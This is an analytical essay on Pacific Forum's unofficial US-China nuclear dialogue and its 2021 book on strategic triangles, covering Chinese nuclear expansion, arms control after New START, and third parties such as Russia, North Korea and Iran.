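# Pacific Forum's research on strategic triangles and US–China nuclear relations

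## Pacific Forum, its nuclear dialogue with China and the idea of strategic triangles

In nuclear policy, a strategic triangle is the set of nuclear relations among the United States, China and a third state or group of states, studied together because what two of the parties do toward each other can change the position of the third. Pacific Forum, a foreign policy institute in Honolulu, has studied such triangles for years. It ran an unofficial nuclear dialogue with Chinese experts from the mid-2000s to 2019. Its central publication on the subject is *US-China Nuclear Relations* (2021), a book of case studies edited by David Santoro, now the institute's president. Much of its other work on the subject appears in Issues and Insights, its series of special reports, conference reports and working papers.

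Joe Vasey, a US Navy admiral, founded Pacific Forum in 1975. Ralph Cossa, who chairs its board, told Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2025) that Vasey had the idea during the Second World War, in a submarine that was running out of air while a Japanese destroyer hunted it. In 1989 the institute merged with the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a large Washington think tank, but by its own account kept its name, board, research programme and responsibility for raising its own money. It became fully independent again in 2018. Pacific Forum's *About Us* page describes a non-profit with more than 30 partner institutes around the Pacific. Its income, $4.38 million in its 2025 tax filing, comes from foundations, governments, companies and individuals, but one Pentagon agency paid for nearly all of the nuclear dialogue.

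### The dialogue, 2004 to 2019

The "China-US Strategic Nuclear Dynamics Dialogue", which began in 2004, was a Track 1.5 dialogue, meaning that officials joined outside experts in a private capacity. Track 1 means official negotiation between governments, and Track 2 means unofficial talks among experts without serving officials. China and the United States had no sustained official talks about nuclear weapons, and the US side hoped the dialogue would lead to some.

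*On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (Santoro and Gromoll, 2020) describes how the dialogue worked. Robert Gromoll is a retired State Department official who, like Santoro, attended many of the rounds. CSIS organised the dialogue for the first couple of years. Pacific Forum then took over with the Naval Postgraduate School, and worked with two Chinese think tanks, one affiliated with the People's Liberation Army and the other with the foreign ministry. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon body concerned with weapons of mass destruction, funded the dialogue. Delegations met about twice a year, alternating between Beijing and Hawaii. Officers from the Chinese missile force did not attend the first rounds. In the late 2000s they sat along the back wall and rarely spoke, and some years later they sat at the table and presented papers.

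Santoro (2022), in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues*, recalls that the first meetings were unfocused and dealt with the news of the moment, with prepared talking points from the Chinese side. The two delegations then found that they were using the same words for different things. To Chinese participants, "deterrence" suggested blackmail, so an American who spoke of strengthening deterrence alarmed them. The term "strategic stability" caused more trouble. In the narrow US sense, it means that no side has reason to strike first or enter an arms race. Chinese experts took it to cover the whole relationship between the two countries, and suspected that an American who wanted stability wanted to stop China's rise.

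So the participants put the issues aside and went back to defining terms, which Santoro and Gromoll estimate took four to five years. The US National Academies and Chinese counterparts were also working on definitions and published a bilingual glossary in 2008. Chinese officials later led work on another glossary in the P5 process, the nuclear talks among China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

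Three more terms came up at almost every meeting. Chinese participants described their policy as minimum deterrence and no first use. Minimum deterrence means keeping only enough nuclear weapons to retaliate after an attack, and no first use is a pledge never to use them first in a conflict. US participants defended extended deterrence, also called the nuclear umbrella, which is the promise to defend an ally, with nuclear weapons if necessary.

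At one session of the dialogue, Chinese participants said that destroying US satellites early in a conflict would calm it down, because US forces depend on them and Washington would have to back off. The Americans answered that such an attack would be highly escalatory and could in some circumstances even justify a nuclear response. The Chinese side seemed not to believe them. This exchange is probably the best single argument for the dialogue, because it revealed that each side held an assumption that could have been disastrous in a crisis.

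Other findings belong to particular rounds:

- In 2011 Chinese participants gave formal presentations on US and Japanese missile defences at sea. They concluded that under certain conditions these could threaten China's deterrent as much as interceptors on land. US experts thought the conditions extremely unlikely.
- At the ninth round, in Beijing in February 2015, some 80 people attended. Cossa, Glosserman and Santoro (2015), in *US-China Strategic Nuclear Relations*, report that official talks looked impossible to the Chinese side if they meant revealing exact warhead numbers, present and planned. Both delegations wanted more work on crises that third parties might set off.
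- At the same round Chinese speakers complained that extended deterrence "molests" China's interests. In earlier years some had conceded, reluctantly, that the umbrella helps to keep Japan and South Korea from building their own bombs.

Santoro and Gromoll call the result a "mixed success". The dialogue never led to official talks, which were its main purpose from the US point of view, and the two sides never agreed on the outline of a stable nuclear relationship. Santoro and Gromoll credit it with improving mutual understanding and building lasting relationships between strategists in both countries. They also judge that both governments gained. Chinese participants received more information, but much of it was already public, while the Americans heard things they could not easily have learned elsewhere. Both writers took part in the dialogue, one as a co-organiser, and its sponsor funded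 their paper. Santoro was more guarded two years later, when he wrote that nobody could say whether the talks had influenced official policy at all.

### The break, Shanghai and after

Accounts of why the dialogue ended in 2019 emphasize different causes. Santoro and Gromoll stress China's refusal to move to Track 1, its failure to host the Beijing rounds of 2018 and 2019, and the falling seniority of its delegates. No missile-force officers came to Hawaii in May 2019, though Santoro and Gromoll allow that US sanctions or visa trouble may have kept the officers away. The US sponsor gave the Chinese side until March 2020 to reschedule, but no meeting followed. *US, China hold first informal nuclear talks in 5 years, eyeing Taiwan* (2024), a Reuters story published by Dawn, says simply that the Trump administration pulled the funding. The two accounts are compatible, since US officials had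 warned for years that they might stop paying for talks that made no progress.

The nuclear talks resumed in March 2024 with a two-day Track 2 meeting in a Shanghai hotel. About half a dozen Americans took part, and the Chinese delegation included several former military officers. The Americans asked whether China might use or threaten nuclear weapons if it were losing a war over Taiwan. According to Santoro, the Chinese delegates said they were "absolutely convinced" that China could win such a war by conventional means. They also said that China still adhered to no first use and minimum deterrence, and wanted neither parity with the United States nor superiority over it.

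A second US delegate, Lyle Morris, confirmed Santoro's account to Reuters. The Chinese delegates did not respond to questions, so the public record of what they said comes from the American side. Their reassurance doesn't settle much, because delegates who are certain of conventional victory have not said what would happen after a conventional defeat, which is the case the Pentagon worries about. US officials and some analysts also doubt that the no-first-use pledge is unconditional. Morris recalled a Chinese delegate citing studies that found China's forces still too vulnerable to a US first strike.

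In January 2026 the two sides still had different priorities. That month Santoro discussed the Track 2 talks at the Japan Institute of International Affairs (JIIA), a Tokyo think tank. According to JIIA's summary, *CDAST Roundtable on U.S.-China Nuclear and Strategic Issues* (2026), the US side is most concerned with whether China's declared policy is consistent with the new weapons it is developing and displaying. The Chinese side wants to address the structural problems in the relationship before discussing arms control. This resembles the disagreement of the 2000s, when Chinese participants asked for trust before transparency and Americans replied that transparency would create trust.

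### The book's design and argument

Third parties came up repeatedly during these talks, which were meant to be bilateral. Chinese participants would stop Americans in the hallway to warn them that Japan was trying to drag the United States into a war with China. Santoro writes that his years in the dialogue shaped the book's approach. Its method, which he calls "US-China-X", focuses on the role of third parties, and each case study examines the United States and China alongside a different X.

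| Chapter | Author | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | David Santoro | Introduction |
| 2 | David Santoro | The US–China nuclear relationship, as a baseline |
| 3 | John Warden | Russia |
| 4 | Robert Einhorn | North Korea and Iran |
| 5 | Brad Glosserman | US allies in Asia, and Taiwan |
| 6 | Toby Dalton | India and Pakistan |
| 7 | David Santoro | Conclusions and advice for US policy |

In the introduction, Santoro sorts earlier scholarship into studies of China's own arsenal and studies of the bilateral relationship, and finds no thorough analysis of how other states influence that relationship. The gap is real but narrower than it sounds, since his notes list a 2002 monograph on the US–Russia–China triangle by Brad Roberts, an American nuclear strategist, and a 2011 article by the political scientist Christopher Twomey that maps several Asian triangles. The book, written after Washington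 had turned to open competition with China, adds a common frame for all the cases. It uses this frame to examine whether third states will play the two powers off against each other, line up behind one of them, or hedge.

Santoro argues that the United States and China are so unequal in nuclear strength that third states have, at least in theory, considerable room to shape the relationship between them. His introduction does not explain why inequality would have this effect, and the reason is not obvious. If inequality does give third states this room, they should lose some of it as China's arsenal grows. But if their influence comes from geography, alliances or their own weapons, a larger Chinese arsenal could just as well increase it.

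The chief argument, as the introduction states it, is that conditions are now ripe for a general nuclear rivalry. The phrase echoes Aaron Friedberg, who argued in 1993 that Asia was "ripe for rivalry" when many of his colleagues expected a long peace there. Santoro adds that the United States and China will not settle the nuclear future alone, because other players will shape it too, and that chances to stabilise matters remain. His advice to US policymakers has four parts:

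1. Concentrate on the major powers, and try to stabilise strategic relations with China and Russia.
2. Pursue negotiations with North Korea and Iran.
3. Integrate more closely, in politics and strategy, with allies and partners in the region.
4. Limit nuclear dangers wherever and whenever possible.

### Why triangles might be unstable

Much of the book's pessimism rests on the idea that three-sided relationships are inherently dangerous. Santoro cites Roberts and Twomey for this idea and, as an earlier source, the British international relations theorist Martin Wight, who wrote in his posthumous *Systems of States* (1977) that "triangles, like duels, are relationships of conflict, and are resolved by war". Wight reasoned that alliances within a triangle keep shifting. Two parties can always combine against the third, and neither can count on the combination lasting.

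More recent writers speak of a security trilemma, in which a step one state takes against a second makes a third feel less secure. In the dialogue, for example, US participants said that missile defences in East Asia were a response to North Korean missiles, and that more North Korean tests would bring more defences. Chinese participants replied that the same radars and interceptors could weaken China's ability to retaliate, and that China might have to build more missiles. Such reactions can continue even when no state intends to harm the third party.

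Santoro acknowledges in an endnote that theorists disagree about whether a world of several powers is less stable. Kenneth Waltz and John Mearsheimer hold that it is, while Hans Morgenthau and E. H. Carr thought it more stable. In the main text, though, he writes that scholarship and game theory support the view that triangles are unstable, and for the game theory he cites work on "truels", or three-way duels.

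### A truel, worked through

A truel is a duel with three people. The best-known version comes from the statistician Frederick Mosteller, and *The Good, the Bad and the Weird* (2013) reprints his puzzle and solution. A, B and C take turns firing in that order, each at a target of their choice. A hits 30% of the time, B always hits, and C hits half the time. Anyone hit is out, and they continue until one person is left. The puzzle is what A should do with the first shot.

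If A misses on purpose, B shoots and eliminates C, the more dangerous of its two opponents. A then gets one shot at B, with a 0.3 chance of hitting. If A misses, B hits A, so A's chance of survival is 0.30.

Suppose instead A aims at B. With probability 0.7 the shot misses and everything goes as before, so A survives with probability 0.30 from there. With probability 0.3 it hits, and A faces C, who shoots first. In each exchange C misses and A hits with probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and both miss, so that the exchange repeats, with probability 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. A therefore wins that duel with probability 0.15 / (1 − 0.35), about 0.23. Altogether:

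0.7 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.23 ≈ 0.28

Aiming at C is the worst idea, because a hit leaves A alone with a perfect shot whose turn it is. Working out the other two players' chances in the same way gives the full picture:

| A's first shot | A survives | B survives | C survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses on purpose | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Aims at B | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| Aims at C | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0 |

The weakest party, A, does best by staying out while the stronger two deal with each other. But this raises A's chance of survival by only two percentage points. It affects the others much more, and C, the middling shot, is certain to die if A holds fire. The result also depends on C's accuracy. University of Notre Dame's *Puzzler 2 Solutions* shows that A should hold fire only if C's hit rate is above 7/17, or about 0.41. If C hits 40% of the time, A should shoot at B. The solution also assumes that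 B will fire when A does not, although B and C could also waste their shots.

A is a poor model for a state with a small arsenal that keeps quiet while larger powers watch each other, because the truel leaves out nuclear retaliation. In the truel, a hit removes the target for good, so it makes sense to shoot first at the most dangerous rival. A state with a secure second strike, meaning weapons that would survive an attack and could answer it, can still fire after being hit. If C gets a single return shot at B, B's chance of surviving an attack on C falls from 0.70 to 0.35. With real arsenals, one retaliatory salvo could destroy cities, so the case for shooting first mostly disappears. It returns only to the extent that a state doubts its second strike, and Chinese participants in the dialogue raised that doubt in almost every session.

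"The Truel" (1997), by D. Marc Kilgour and Steven Brams, seems only partly to support Santoro, who cites it as confirming that triangles are unstable. This reading relies on *Truel in the Sun* (2020), which summarises the paper and quotes its conclusions. Kilgour and Brams found that small changes in the rules can change the best play. Some of their results fit Wight's view, above all "the fragility of pacts", but others suggest that triangles can be stable. When the players are perfect shots with unlimited bullets, the truel may end with more than one survivor, because nobody wants to fire first. An indefinite number of rounds also discourages shooting, since no one can plan to have the last shot.

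*Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Truels*, a further paper by the two men with Walter Bossert, is less comforting. In the games they study, everyone holding fire is never a Nash equilibrium, which means that at least one player can always do better by breaking the truce alone. But in truels with simultaneous fire, universal restraint can hold up under cooperative game theory, which allows players to act together. In these models, whether a triangle ends in war depends on the rules. For nuclear states, the rules that matter are whether the victim can shoot back and whether anyone expects a last round.

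### An American view of the triangle

The main published criticism of *US-China Nuclear Relations* is that its contributors are "exclusively American". Matthew Wunderlich, a US Air Force officer, makes this objection in a review for *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, a US Air Force journal. He praises the book's framework but argues that the choice of contributors creates a selection bias. The objection matters more for this book than for most, because a study of how third states react to US–China rivalry depends on knowing how those states see it, and no chapter is by a Chinese, Russian, Japanese, Korean or South Asian author.

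The dialogue partly answers this. Before he edited the book, Santoro had for years heard Chinese officers and scholars argue their case, and sometimes argue with one another. But the public accounts of those conversations were mostly written by Americans. The report on the 2015 round is labelled "US Perspectives", and Cossa and colleagues state that it is not a consensus document. Santoro and Gromoll based their 2020 assessment largely on such reports. In 2022 Santoro cited a 2012 study, which Pacific Forum produced with a US contractor and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, as an example of the joint research the dialogues needed. Pacific Forum has since widened its authorship somewhat, notably with a 2025 report by Southeast Asian writers.

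## Russia, China's nuclear build-up and arms control

The United States, Russia and China have the world's three largest nuclear arsenals. China's has changed a great deal since Pacific Forum's book came out in 2021. That June, independent analysts reported more than 100 new missile silos in China's western desert, and they soon found more. Santoro (2022), in *Next Steps for the US-China Strategic Nuclear Relationship*, took the silos as a sign that China had decided to "go big, fast". Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, counts some 320 silos in three fields, all built for solid-fuelled intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs).

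China still has far fewer warheads than the United States or Russia. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, estimates that it had about 600 in July 2026. The US Defense Department expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. The Associated Press's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) gives more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia, but these totals appear to include retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. The 3,750 warheads that the State Department declared for the US stockpile in 2021 are a better basis for comparison.

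| Year | China's warheads | Share of a US stockpile of 3,750 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 290 | 8% |
| 2021 | 350 | 9% |
| July 2026 | 600 | 16% |
| 2030 (US forecast) | more than 1,000 | 27% or more |

### How close is parity?

In April 2022 Santoro presented the book at the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP). According to VCDNP's summary, *The Future of US-China Nuclear Relations* (2022), he said China was "quickly approaching parity with US nuclear capabilities". Six months later, in his introduction to *Next Steps*, he wrote that China was "a long way" from parity with the United States or Russia.

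The figures support the October version. China added about 45 warheads a year between 2019 and mid-2026, and would have to add about 90 a year to reach 1,000 by the end of 2030. Even at that pace, it would need another 35 years to match the US stockpile of 3,750, assuming that stockpile did not change.

Perhaps Santoro meant the variety of weapons rather than their number. By 2022 China was close to having an effective triad of nuclear forces on land, at sea and in the air. But its sea-based force remains limited. China had launched six ballistic missile submarines by then, each with 12 missiles. In July 2026 it apparently tested the JL-2 missile at full range for the first time. The JL-2 cannot reach the continental United States from waters near China, though Kristensen and colleagues add that the Pentagon believes a longer-range model has replaced it on patrol. According to the Vienna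 summary, Santoro also said that China's forces were too small for a first strike, which is hard to reconcile with near-parity.

At the same event he ranked three paths to nuclear use:

1. The greatest risk is that China answers a conventional US attack with nuclear weapons, especially if it believes it is losing.
2. Unauthorised use is a moderate risk, because command and control may not keep up with the new weapons.
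3. A pre-emptive strike is a low risk, because China lacks the forces for one and the United States has no interest in a nuclear war with China.

The first path would break China's no-first-use pledge, the subject of the question Chinese delegates left open in Shanghai in 2024. Gerald Brown, a defence analyst who contributed to *Next Steps*, explains how this could happen unintentionally. China's nuclear and conventional submarines share command centres, and its DF-26 missile can carry either kind of warhead, so US attacks on conventional targets could destroy part of China's nuclear deterrent. Chinese commanders might conclude that this was deliberate. Brown sees the same danger in Chinese attacks on US conventional forces, which share communications with US nuclear forces. The third ranking looks less secure than the others because China's growing arsenal removes part of the reason for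 it.

### The "lesser included case"

For most of the nuclear age, Washington and Moscow planned their nuclear forces mainly against each other. According to Santoro's summary of John Warden's chapter in the 2021 book, both regarded China as a "lesser included case", meaning that forces large enough for the main rival would also be enough for China. This is why only the United States and Russia built an arms control relationship.

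Zhang, a nuclear policy researcher at Harvard who works from Chinese-language sources, describes a 1965 Chinese missile plan aimed at both superpowers. The DF-3, for example, was meant for Soviet cities and for US bases in Japan and the Philippines. After the Sino-Soviet border clashes of 1969, the Soviet Union became the main threat and China adapted the programme to it. By the 1980s China's leaders thought their force sufficient because it could strike back at Soviet cities. They stopped enlarging it and stopped producing fissile material, although it could hardly retaliate against the United States, by then almost an ally. The Soviet Union therefore shaped the US–China nuclear balance long before Pacific Forum began studying strategic triangles.

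Warden's other main point, in Santoro's summary, is that US competition with authoritarian powers has pushed Russia and China closer together, including on nuclear matters. That competition is probably only part of the reason. In the 1990s, well before Washington adopted that policy, China and Russia agreed not to use nuclear weapons first against each other or to target each other. They also accepted annual inspections of military forces along their border, in an agreement with three Central Asian states. Brown cites these agreements as evidence that China is not hostile to all arms control.

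With two large rivals, US planners face a problem they could avoid under the old assumption. If the United States used much of its force against Russia, it would have to deter China with what remained. In Vienna, Santoro said he was worried about how Washington would react to facing two major nuclear powers for the first time. He thought a conventional build-up was more likely than a nuclear one, and that Russia and China were unlikely to integrate their arsenals.

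New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian arsenals, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. If US planners wanted to be able to destroy China's 320 new silos and assigned two warheads to each, they would need 640, about 41% of the old limit, in addition to whatever they reserved for Russia. If they only wanted to be able to retaliate against Chinese cities and industry, the silos would add nothing to the requirement. The case for a larger US arsenal therefore depends heavily on whether the United States insists on counterforce, the ability to destroy an opponent's nuclear weapons, which US plans have long included. Zhang argues that the extent of China's build-up will itself depend on US counterforce and missile defence, so a US expansion aimed at the silos could lead China to build more weapons.

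### A treaty with Russia, ended partly over China

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 barred the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, from having ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. China never joined, and missiles in that range came to make up most of its missile force. While Russia complied, the United States accepted a disadvantage in Asia in return for a benefit in Europe. That benefit shrank once Russia violated the treaty, while the disadvantage kept growing as China built more missiles.

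The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty in 2019. In *Next Steps*, Santoro describes this as a response to Russia's violation but "also because of China". He points to the first US test of a conventional missile in the formerly banned range, soon after the treaty ended, when Defense Secretary Mark Esper spoke of the need to "deter Chinese bad behavior". Brown goes further in the same volume, writing that China's missiles "largely inspired" the end of the treaty. Esper's remark doesn't settle which of them is right, because he made it after the decision to withdraw and was explaining why Washington wanted the new missile, and nobody can say whether the United States would have left if Russia had been complying.

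Either way, the case supports the book's method better than most. The treaty was with Russia but half of the US reasoning for leaving it concerned China, so a study of either relationship alone would be incomplete. The withdrawal also drew a reaction from China, whose officials condemned it as part of a US search for "absolute security". Santoro finds similarly mixed motives in the 2018 decisions to modify some submarine-launched missiles and to develop a nuclear sea-launched cruise missile, with Russia the main reason and China "an important driver". In Vienna, however, he had said that US posture had not changed in direct response to China's build-up, partly because Washington wanted Chinese help with Iran and North Korea. The two statements are compatible only if a decision driven mainly by Russia does not count as a "direct" response to China.

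### What drives the two arsenals

David Logan, a scholar of China's military, gives the most systematic account of motives in *Next Steps*. He identifies three drivers on the US side: the threat from smaller nuclear or would-be nuclear states, promises to defend allies, and Congress. The first led to missile defences on which Washington has spent roughly $200 billion since leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Chinese participants in the dialogue had objected to these defences for years.

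Congressional politics, as well as strategy, shapes US nuclear policy. Senators from states that host ICBMs have long promoted the missiles. The Obama administration began modernising US nuclear weapons partly to win Senate votes for New START, and approval also depended on missile defence. The treaty limited the US and Russian arsenals, but winning approval for it helped to secure money for the systems that worry China.

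Logan again finds three drivers on the Chinese side. The one most consistent with China's past behaviour is doubt about its second-strike capability, which came up throughout the dialogue. Models of nuclear exchanges suggest that this doubt is reasonable, especially when Chinese forces are at low readiness. The second is the general decline in US–China relations, which began in mid-2016 according to a database at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The decline may have strengthened officials who already wanted more nuclear weapons. The third is a desire for status. In 2009 the commander and the political commissar of China's missile force called for an arsenal "commensurate with our country's status as a major power", and such language has since become routine.

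If China is building mainly to protect its ability to retaliate, US restraint could slow the build-up, but restraint would have much less effect if the build-up is driven by prestige or by military bureaucracies. Logan thought in 2022 that the evidence fitted several explanations, and that China's silence encouraged outsiders to assume the worst.

Zhang treats survivability as the main motive for the build-up. He argues that Beijing came to see the United States as its main adversary after 2011 and set the scale of the new force during the military reforms of 2015–16. If so, the trade war, the pandemic and the INF withdrawal came too late to determine that scale, though they may have sped up the work. Status could also have been a motive on this timeline, since the missile force's leaders were already invoking it in 2009.

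China has also expanded its conventional missile force faster than its nuclear one, which complicates the claim that it is turning to nuclear weapons. In 2003 the missile force had about 120 conventional launchers and 60 nuclear ones. By 2021, according to the estimates Logan uses, it had 560 conventional and 190 nuclear. Recent Chinese military textbooks stress the limits of nuclear deterrence and the advantages of precise conventional weapons. Logan found no evidence that China had become more willing to use nuclear weapons, although it had begun practicing launch on warning, which means firing before incoming missiles land.

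### Behaviour before numbers

Brown's argument about arms control starts from the unequal arsenals in the table above. China had no reason to accept a ceiling of 350 warheads while the United States kept 3,750, and Washington would not cut to China's level. Brown therefore proposes that the two countries first limit behaviour that could start or escalate a war. He draws on the strategist Thomas Schelling, who complained in 1985 that US–Soviet negotiators had become preoccupied with numbers and lost interest in which weapons were dangerous.

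Brown would begin with talks, crisis hotlines and visits to missile defence sites, and leave formal treaties for much later. The two countries might make nuclear and conventional versions of a missile easier to tell apart, or separate parts of their nuclear command systems from systems that would be attacked in a conventional war. They could also discuss missiles with several warheads, which give an opponent an incentive to strike first. He insists that the talks cover missile defence, because China will not discuss its offensive weapons otherwise.

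Even this programme looks ambitious given China's record. US officials have called existing hotlines that rang for hours in empty rooms. China has also changed its conditions for joining nuclear reductions. In 1982 it asked the superpowers to cut their arsenals by half. In 1988 it wanted further drastic cuts, and in 1995 it added the abolition of tactical nuclear weapons and missile defences. By 2021 the US stockpile had fallen by more than 80% from its 1990 level, so the United States met its part of the original condition long ago. Chinese officials now say they will join "when conditions are ripe", which Santoro takes to mean when US and Russian numbers come closer to China's. China is now narrowing that gap by expanding its own arsenal.

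Brown's own argument has a difficulty too. No first use is already a rule about behaviour, and he reports that US planners give it little weight because nobody can verify it. Many of his proposals would face the same doubt in wartime. The proposals that give the other side something to inspect, such as visible differences between missiles, seem the most promising.

### Is no first use a diversion?

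China has proposed that the five recognised nuclear powers conclude a treaty on mutual no first use. William Alberque, a former NATO arms control official, argued in 2025 that the proposal is a diversion. His suspicion is understandable. The treaty would not limit China's warheads or silos, and it would require little change from China, which already claims to follow the policy. The United States would have to give up an option that its allies value.

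In November 2025 the Chinese government restated its pledge in an arms control white paper, which also promised to keep its forces "at the minimum level required for national security". Zhang takes this language seriously. He thinks China still applies its old standard, a reliable ability to strike back, but needs a larger force to meet it because the United States is a much harder opponent than the Soviet Union was in the 1980s. He also thinks parity is impossible and sees continuing limits in readiness and at sea.

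Zhang could be right about the arsenal and Alberque about the treaty, because a government can build weapons for retaliation and still use a disarmament proposal to deflect pressure to limit them. The weakness in Zhang's reading is that a "minimum" that rises with the opponent's capabilities has no fixed ceiling, so almost any number of weapons could fit it. His prediction that US choices will determine how far China builds up is easier to test. If Washington held back on missile defence and counterforce and China kept building at the same rate, that would count against his account.

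Silos can make a retaliatory force harder to destroy, and Brown accepts that they could improve stability if China explained them. But he worries that a more secure deterrent might embolden China to attack Taiwan with conventional forces. Logan adds that outsiders do not know whether Chinese officials would consider a demonstration strike on China's own territory a breach of its no-first-use pledge.

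### The five powers after Ukraine

When *Next Steps* appeared, the P5 process was one of the few places where US and Chinese officials discussed nuclear weapons. It began in 2009, and one of its founders, the British politician Lord Browne, had come to call it a "cartel" of nuclear states. In January 2022 the five governments declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". After Russia invaded Ukraine the following month, Heather Williams, a nuclear policy scholar, set out five possible futures for the process.

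| Scenario | What would happen | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse | The group stops meeting, or a member asks to end it | Washington loses a rare channel to Beijing |
| Minimisation | Three or four members continue, probably without Russia | China must decide whether to stand with Moscow |
| Pause and pivot | The five skip a year, or meet privately on a smaller agenda | Other states accuse them of neglecting disarmament |
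| Status quo ante | Meetings continue as before the war | The United States undercuts its own effort to isolate Russia |
| Expansion | The group takes up the war and crisis communication | China suspects a first step towards arms control |

Williams thought "pause and pivot" was the most likely outcome, and its milder version seems closest to what happened. Working-level officials from all five countries met in 2023 with little publicity. She also considered a separate dialogue among Washington, Beijing and Moscow but judged it highly unlikely in the political climate of 2022.

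### New START's end and the Shenzhen meeting

New START expired in February 2026, leaving no treaty limits on the US and Russian nuclear arsenals, the world's two largest. President Trump wants a new agreement that includes China. The Associated Press notes that China has less reason to accept limits while its arsenal is so much smaller than the other two. Brown made the same argument in 2022, and it still holds with China at 600 warheads.

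On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen for 90 minutes. In a joint declaration, they repeated the sentence about nuclear war from January 2022 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they gave no timetable and did not mention negotiations on a three-way reduction treaty. Putin acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it.

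The meeting made Williams's forecast about a three-way dialogue out of date, at least at the level of leaders. It also included Russia and left out Britain and France, the reverse of the smaller P5 she had imagined. The agenda was closer to Brown's preference for risk reduction than to Trump's for numerical limits. William Yang of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, told Cole for *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin's Summit* (2026) that China had avoided committing to a three-way nuclear negotiation it considers unfair.

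China's agreement to an official dialogue on nuclear risks still goes beyond what Pacific Forum's unofficial talks achieved in 15 years. Its importance depends on whether the dialogue takes place. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the three countries would stay in contact at working level, but the leaders set no date for nuclear talks.

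## North Korea, Iran and the allies of the United States

The three leaders in Shenzhen promised to talk about preventing proliferation, on which Washington and Beijing had worked together for years. Robert Einhorn, a former State Department official, wrote the 2021 book's chapter on the subject, in which the third parties are North Korea and Iran. According to Santoro's introduction, Einhorn treats both as "pariah states" that violate international laws and norms. The United States and China broadly agree on this, but China usually favours diplomacy, while the United States is more willing to impose sanctions and does not rule out force.

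Both states can exploit this disagreement. They can turn to China for trade or for a veto at the United Nations, and China has more reason to help them when its own relations with Washington are bad. Santoro calls exploiting a rivalry in this way "triangulation", a term that comes from Henry Kissinger's policy of playing on the split between the Soviet Union and China. Other states could try it too. In Santoro's 2022 volume, Miles Pomper and Sanjana Gogna cite the political scientist Vipin Narang's warning that Saudi Arabia, which has ties to both powers, might move openly towards a bomb while Washington and Beijing shield it from punishment.

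### What Chinese help was worth

For years US officials saw China as part of the solution to North Korea and Iran. In a 2022 online talk for VCDNP, Santoro said the United States had not changed its nuclear posture in direct response to China's build-up because it wanted to keep China's help. If he is right, North Korea and Iran unintentionally delayed US nuclear competition with China. But in his introduction to the book, he also gives a simpler reason, that US officials thought China's arsenal was small enough to ignore. Both reasons would have led to the same policy, so we can't tell from the policy alone which mattered more.

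China's record on North Korea suggests that its help did not depend on US restraint. It voted for UN sanctions after every North Korean nuclear test from 2006 to 2016 but enforced them half-heartedly. It cooperated most in 2017, when it backed three more resolutions and, according to diplomats who spoke to the Korea specialist Duyeon Kim, enforced them. In her chapter of the 2022 volume, Kim links this to the Trump administration's threat of secondary sanctions, which would have punished Chinese companies for dealing with North Korea. China supported the third resolution in December 2017, the same month a US national security strategy first called it a "revisionist power". Enforcement slackened in 2018, once Kim Jong Un began meeting the South Korean and US presidents.

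### "A bridge too far"

Duyeon Kim's chapter, "A Bridge Too Far", concludes that US–China cooperation on the Korean Peninsula is just that. One obstacle was North Korea itself, which in 2022 was preoccupied with the pandemic, its economy and its weapons. Diplomats told her that the country had ignored a dozen or more approaches from the Biden administration.

The other obstacle, Kim argues, was that China had begun to treat North Korea as an asset against Washington. Some Chinese scholars had long called the North a liability because its weapons gave the United States a pretext for more forces in the region. In May 2022 China and Russia vetoed new UN sanctions on North Korea for the first time, after 16 rounds of missile tests that year. South Korean experts and former diplomats suggested to Kim that North Korea could tie down US forces during a war over Taiwan by provoking clashes at the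 inter-Korean border or even attacking US bases.

The veto is much better evidence than the Taiwan scenario, which rests on outsiders' guesses about what Xi Jinping might want. But Kim also reports contrary evidence from officials of other governments, who told her that China was quietly discouraging a seventh nuclear test, which many people expected that year. Alexander Hynd and Max Broad, writing in Pacific Forum's *The US and Its Indo-Pacific Allies* in May 2025, still counted only six tests. Chinese pressure may have helped prevent a seventh, though North Korea could have had its own reasons to wait.

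Hynd and Broad complicate any analysis built on triangles. North Korea has become much less isolated since Russia invaded Ukraine, because its ties with Moscow have greatly improved. China is no longer its only powerful protector, so even full US–China agreement would put less pressure on North Korea than it would have in 2017.

### Where cooperation worked

Pomper and Gogna are more hopeful and can point to concrete results. Chinese-built research reactors in several countries ran on highly enriched uranium, the easiest material to make a nuclear bomb from. American and Chinese laboratories converted the reactors in Ghana (2017) and Nigeria (2018) to a fuel unsuitable for weapons. The two governments also set up a centre in China, open since 2015, that trains people to protect nuclear material from theft.

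The United States and China also helped negotiate the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which required it to cut its stock of low-enriched uranium by 98% and its centrifuges by about two-thirds. They led a working group to redesign Iran's Arak reactor so that its spent fuel would contain only traces of plutonium. The United States left the deal in 2018, and the work on Arak stalled.

Official annual talks on nuclear security lapsed in the late 2010s. By 2022 China wanted to revive them, but the United States was unsure whether they suited its new China policy. China had refused to go further in the talks on the two countries' own arsenals. Each government seems to have held back where it thought the other had more to gain. US officials suspected China of using civilian nuclear technology for its navy, and they had sanctioned Chinese companies for supplying Iran's missile programme.

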